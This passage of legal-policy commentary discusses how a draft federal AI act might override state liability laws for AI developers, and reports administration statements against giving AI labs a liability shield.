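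The first draft's effect on state lawsuits is less clear. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes it as overriding state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, where development covers what a developer does before deployment. Ordinary negligence law applies to everybody, so it probably does not regulate AI development "specifically". A state law that made developers strictly liable for designated models might well count, especially if it based liability on how they trained the models. The draft leaves states free to regulate use and deployment, but courts would have to decide whether a harmful release was a fault in training or in deployment. The September draft raises a similar question because, as Stan reports, it would override state AI laws while creating its own duty of care.

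The administration has so far opposed special protection for developers. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that Bessent told a House committee in September that liability was the best way to guarantee safety. According to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he also said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories. A federal approval process could become such a shield if approval protected a developer in court, so a bill creating such a process should state plainly that approval gives no such protection.
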